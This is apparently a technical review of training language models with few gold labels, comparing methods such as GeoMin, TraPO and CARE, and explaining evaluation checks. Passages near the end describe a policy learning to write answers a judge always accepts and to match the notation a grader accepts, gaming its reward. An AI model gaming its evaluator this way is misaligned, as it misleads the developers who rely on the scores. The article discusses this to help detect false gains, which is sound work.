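Suppose five of eight samples agree. If each of the five has $a_k = 0.4$ and each of the other three has $a_k = -0.2$, the score is 0.325. If the signs are reversed, so that the majority resembles wrong answers and the minority resembles right ones, the score is −0.325. GeoMin sorts the problems into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and trains on the high-scoring one. That group contained 88.5% of all the problems where the majority answer was right, and the majority answer was right on 89.5% of the group's problems.

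### Whether a tenth of the labels can beat all of them

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, with labels for 10% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. The table also includes Zhu and colleagues' figures for majority voting with 10% of the labels.

| Training | Share of problems with labels | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
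|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 42.7% | 67.0% |
| Majority vote and gold labels | 10% | 43.2% | 67.8% |
| TraPO | 10% | 43.8% | 67.2% |
| GeoMin | 10% | 47.9% | 69.5% |
| Gold labels only | 100% | 46.7% | 69.0% or 70.0% |

Full supervision probably beat GeoMin by half a point on the general benchmarks, although *DE-Venus* reports that GeoMin did better on both sets of benchmarks. *DE-Venus* gives full supervision's general score as 69.0%, but *GeoMin* gives it as 70.0%, which matches the average of the three individual scores listed in that paper.

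On mathematics, GeoMin beat full supervision by 1.2 points, but full supervision was a weak baseline. When Zhu and colleagues left out the stage that uses unlabelled problems, the score fell by 1.7 points to about 46.2%, still within half a point of full supervision. Labels for the other 90% of the problems therefore added very little in this setup. One reason may be that every run lasted 400 steps, so a policy with fewer labelled problems trained on each of them more often. GeoMin also triples the advantages on labelled problems where the hidden states of right and wrong answers overlap. A fairer baseline would be trained on all the labels with the same extra weight.

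The lead is also small enough that chance could have affected it. The comparison doesn't report the spread between runs, and in a smaller experiment with TraPO, the average over three runs had a spread of 0.4 points. The same two researchers led all three papers, so independent groups have yet to confirm the result.

TraPO's best-known result has a similar weakness. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, it scored 45.6%, compared with 45.5% for a policy trained on 45,000 labelled problems. But Yang and colleagues took the 45.5% figure from another team's paper, and they link their result to earlier evidence that many epochs on a small dataset can beat fewer epochs on a large one. On another dataset, TraPO with 2,000 labelled and 6,000 unlabelled problems scored 1.2 points lower on mathematics than training on 8,000 labelled problems, and 2.4 points higher on the general benchmarks.

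Comparing against training on the same labels alone is more informative. Adding well-chosen unlabelled problems improved results by 3.2 points with 1,000 labels and 2.5 points with 4,000 in the TraPO experiments, and by 1.7 points in the GeoMin experiment. These gains are useful, but they do not show that a tenth of the labels can generally replace the full set.

A test on loan applications is closer to the situation of a developer who has to pay experts for labels. The task in *DE-Venus* was to predict a customer's credit limit range, with 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones for training. On a scale where training on the labelled cases alone scores 100, adding the unlabelled cases scored 97 with majority-vote rewards, 111 with TraPO and 114 with GeoMin. The company withheld the actual accuracies, so GeoMin's 14% relative gain could be a few percentage points or many.

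Both methods can only select problems on which the majority is already right. GeoMin also needs the policy to solve some of the labelled problems, because it fits a distribution to the right answers. On a task the policy almost never solves, both methods would add few problems.

### Choosing which problems to label

In the experiments above, the labelled problems were not chosen for what their labels would add. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, looked for the problems where a label would help most. A gold label changes nothing if the majority is already right. If the majority is wrong, the size of the change can be measured as the distance between two lists of GRPO advantages for the same samples, one calculated with the gold label and the other with the vote:

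$$d = \lVert A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{vote}} \rVert.$$

Suppose five of eight samples give the same wrong answer, two are right and one is wrong in another way. The majority vote gives each of the five an advantage of +0.77 and each right answer −1.29. The gold label gives each right answer +1.73 and every other answer −0.58. The distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.28, close to the maximum of 5.66. If none of the eight samples were right, the gold label would only cancel the undeserved rewards, and the distance would be 2.83. If all eight gave the same wrong answer, every advantage would be zero with or without the label, so the distance would also be zero.

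By this measure, labels are most valuable when only a minority of the policy's answers to a problem are right, but some still are. If the policy never solves a problem, the money might be better spent on a worked solution that can provide hints.

Wang and colleagues trained models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using labels for 20% of each batch and majority votes for the rest. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

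| Problems with gold labels | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the most scattered answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% with the largest $d$ | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Gupta and Joshi summarize the study as showing that gold labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the problems were targeted but not when they were chosen at random. However, targeting the problems with the largest $d$ only mostly prevented collapse, and it did no better than random choice on the smallest model. Calculating $d$ also requires the gold label for every problem, so the method cannot reduce labeling costs.

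CARE, the practical version, uses two small classifiers whose inputs are the model's hidden states, the spread of its answers and their lengths. The first estimates whether the majority answer is correct. For the doubtful problems, the second predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, and CARE calculates $d$ from that prediction. For the two larger models, CARE trains on the majority answer for the 25% of problems where it looks most reliable, gets gold labels for the 20% with the largest predicted $d$, and drops the other 55%.

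Dropping problems may matter as much as choosing well which ones to label. When Wang and colleagues removed only the wrong votes, training stayed stable. The other ways of choosing problems to label also worked better when the policy trained on the labelled problems alone. Labelling a random 20% did badly because the policy also trained on unfiltered votes for the remaining 80%. But choosing carefully still helps somewhat, since CARE did worse when it picked at random among the doubtful problems.

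The share of the dataset that needs gold labels may also be higher than 20%. The budget applies to each batch, and training went through the data twice. If CARE chose different problems the second time, it would need labels for up to 40% of the dataset.

The benefit was larger on logic puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 3.6% with votes alone, 6.4% with random labels and 21.0% with CARE, about the same as the 20.9% it scored with all the labels. With Phi-4-mini, a model from a different family, CARE also matched full supervision on mathematics.

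Another experiment in *DE-Venus* supports leaving problems out. It used gold labels for the 29% of problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base seemed least certain and dropped the 42% on which it seemed most certain. The best measure of uncertainty, PivotTrace, counts turning points in the model's attention as it reasons. The resulting policy scored 0.3 points higher on mathematics and 0.6 points higher on general benchmarks than one trained on every problem with its gold label. With the same labels but no problems dropped, it did slightly worse.

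### Checking the majority answer from outside

Some outside checks cost much less than an expert's label. JURY-RL, for example, translates the majority answer to a question into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean, so one check covers all the samples for that question. Samples that agree with the majority answer earn the usual reward only if the proof succeeds.

Gupta and Joshi report that rewards from a proof check matched gold rewards for three models. For one of them, the average score over nine benchmarks was 35.40 with the proof check and 35.56 with gold labels. Only 84.5% of the answers that the check accepted were right, because a formal statement can misstate the question.

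Even an imperfect check can help a lot. Suppose the majority answer is right on half the questions, and the check accepts 80% of the right majority answers and 15% of the wrong ones. It then accepts an answer on 47.5% of the questions, and 84% of these answers are right, compared with 50% without the check. However, more than half of the questions no longer provide a majority label. Proof checks also work only where a program can translate the question into formal mathematics, which excludes most medical or legal questions.

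Ordinary majority voting gave the wrong answer on 73% of AIME 2024 problems. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues used a tool to check individual samples and gave the approved ones extra weight in the vote. Only 25% to 39% of the approved answers were right, but according to Gupta and Joshi, the weighted vote still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Counting only the approved answers made training worse.

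Giving extra votes to samples the tool approves can let weak evidence decide a close vote without overruling a clear one. Suppose that of 16 samples, six give the same wrong answer, four give the right one and six give various others. The tool approves three of the right samples, one of the six that share a wrong answer and four of the others, so only 3 of its 8 approvals are correct. If each approved sample counts as three votes, the right answer still wins by 10 to 8. On an easier question, ten samples are right, but the tool approves only two samples, which share a wrong answer. A filter that keeps only approved samples would make that answer the label, while the weighted vote keeps the right one by 10 to 6.

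### Measuring accuracy with a judge and a few gold labels

Gold labels are also needed to measure the result of training. A judge can mark thousands of answers, but it may be too generous or too strict. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, uses a small gold set to correct for this. Experts mark $n$ randomly chosen answers, and the judge marks those and a much larger set of $N$. The estimate of accuracy is

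$$\hat\theta = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n),$$

where $\bar y_n$ is the share of the $n$ answers that the experts accept, $\bar f_n$ the share of the same answers that the judge accepts, and $\bar f_N$ the share it accepts in the large set. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the judge counts.

Suppose experts accept 53 of 100 answers. The judge accepts 54 of the same 100 but only 50% of a set of 10,000, which suggests that the 100 questions were slightly easier than average. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the estimate falls from 53% to 50.6%. If the judge is too generous by the same amount on both sets, the error cancels when one of its acceptance rates is subtracted from the other.

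The amount of gold labelling this saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's marks and the experts'. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and an unlimited number of judged answers, $n$ gold labels are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If the policy is right half the time and the judge agrees with the experts on 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the correlation between the judge's and the experts' labels is $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. Adding the judge's labels to 100 gold labels then gives at most the precision of about 156 gold labels alone, which lowers the standard error from 5 percentage points to 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the simplest version of the method, the precision is only that of 125 gold labels.

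The same judge helps less as the policy improves. If the policy is right 90% of the time and the judge still marks 80% of answers correctly, the correlation falls to 0.41, and 100 gold labels are worth only about 120. Dorner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half. A more accurate judge can save more. For a policy that is right half the time, a judge that marks 90% of answers correctly could make 100 labels worth nearly 280. But for the most capable models, a more accurate judge may not exist.

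Training against the judge can also lower the correlation. If the policy learns to write answers that the judge always accepts, adding the judge's marks to 100 gold labels makes the estimate no more precise. The estimate remains unbiased as long as experts mark new answers from the trained policy. Gold labels on answers from before training would not reveal the problem.

### Checks that expose a false gain

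A gold test set is reliable only if the developer keeps it out of training and does not use it to choose checkpoints or settings. Otherwise, the final score partly reflects picking the run that happened to do best on those examples. When there are few gold labels, keeping a separate test set means giving up some that could have been used for training.

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a policy that is right half the time, the 95% margin is about ±10 points with 100 questions and ±4.4 with 500. Comparing two policies is more precise when both answer the same questions. If exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions, the margin on their difference is about ±9 points with 100 questions and ±4 with 500. Confirming a lead of 1.2 points, like GeoMin's, would take more than 5,000 questions. Repeated attempts at each question reduce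 the noise from sampling answers, but not from having few questions.

A small set of gold labels is enough to detect collapse. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. Checking the policy's current answers against a hundred gold labels at regular intervals would reveal a drop this large.

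The program that grades the test can also produce a false gain. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers were given the same correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. A policy that learns the notation its checker accepts will therefore appear to have learned mathematics. The gold answers need checking too, since about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, have errors.

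Testing on newly written problems guards against a model having seen the test, and testing a second model family shows whether a gain depends on one model's earlier training. With the same mixture of labelled and unlabelled problems, TraPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 19.0% to 41.0% on mathematics, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 17.1% to 20.7%. Training with gold labels for every problem brought Qwen to 41.9% and Llama to 20.2%, so most of the difference between their gains came from the models rather than the missing labels.

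An average can also hide what a policy has lost. Pass@k is the share of problems that a policy solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A policy that always solves half the problems and one that solves every problem half the time both score 50% with a single attempt. With eight attempts, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.6%. If a policy gets $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem right, the usual estimate for that problem is

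$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 right answers out of 16, for example, pass@8 is 77%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of label-free training in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. Pass@k is less useful for multiple-choice questions, because someone guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Breaking results down by question type can also help. In one audio task, about two-thirds of the gain came from a single template.

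Finally, a developer can train a copy of the model on random rewards, with everything else unchanged, and compare the two gains. The main TraPO experiments did not include this control, although they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a combination for which random rewards had produced most of the gain that correct rewards did. The missing control casts more doubt on the total gain over the starting model than on the differences between methods, since every method could have benefited from the same effect.
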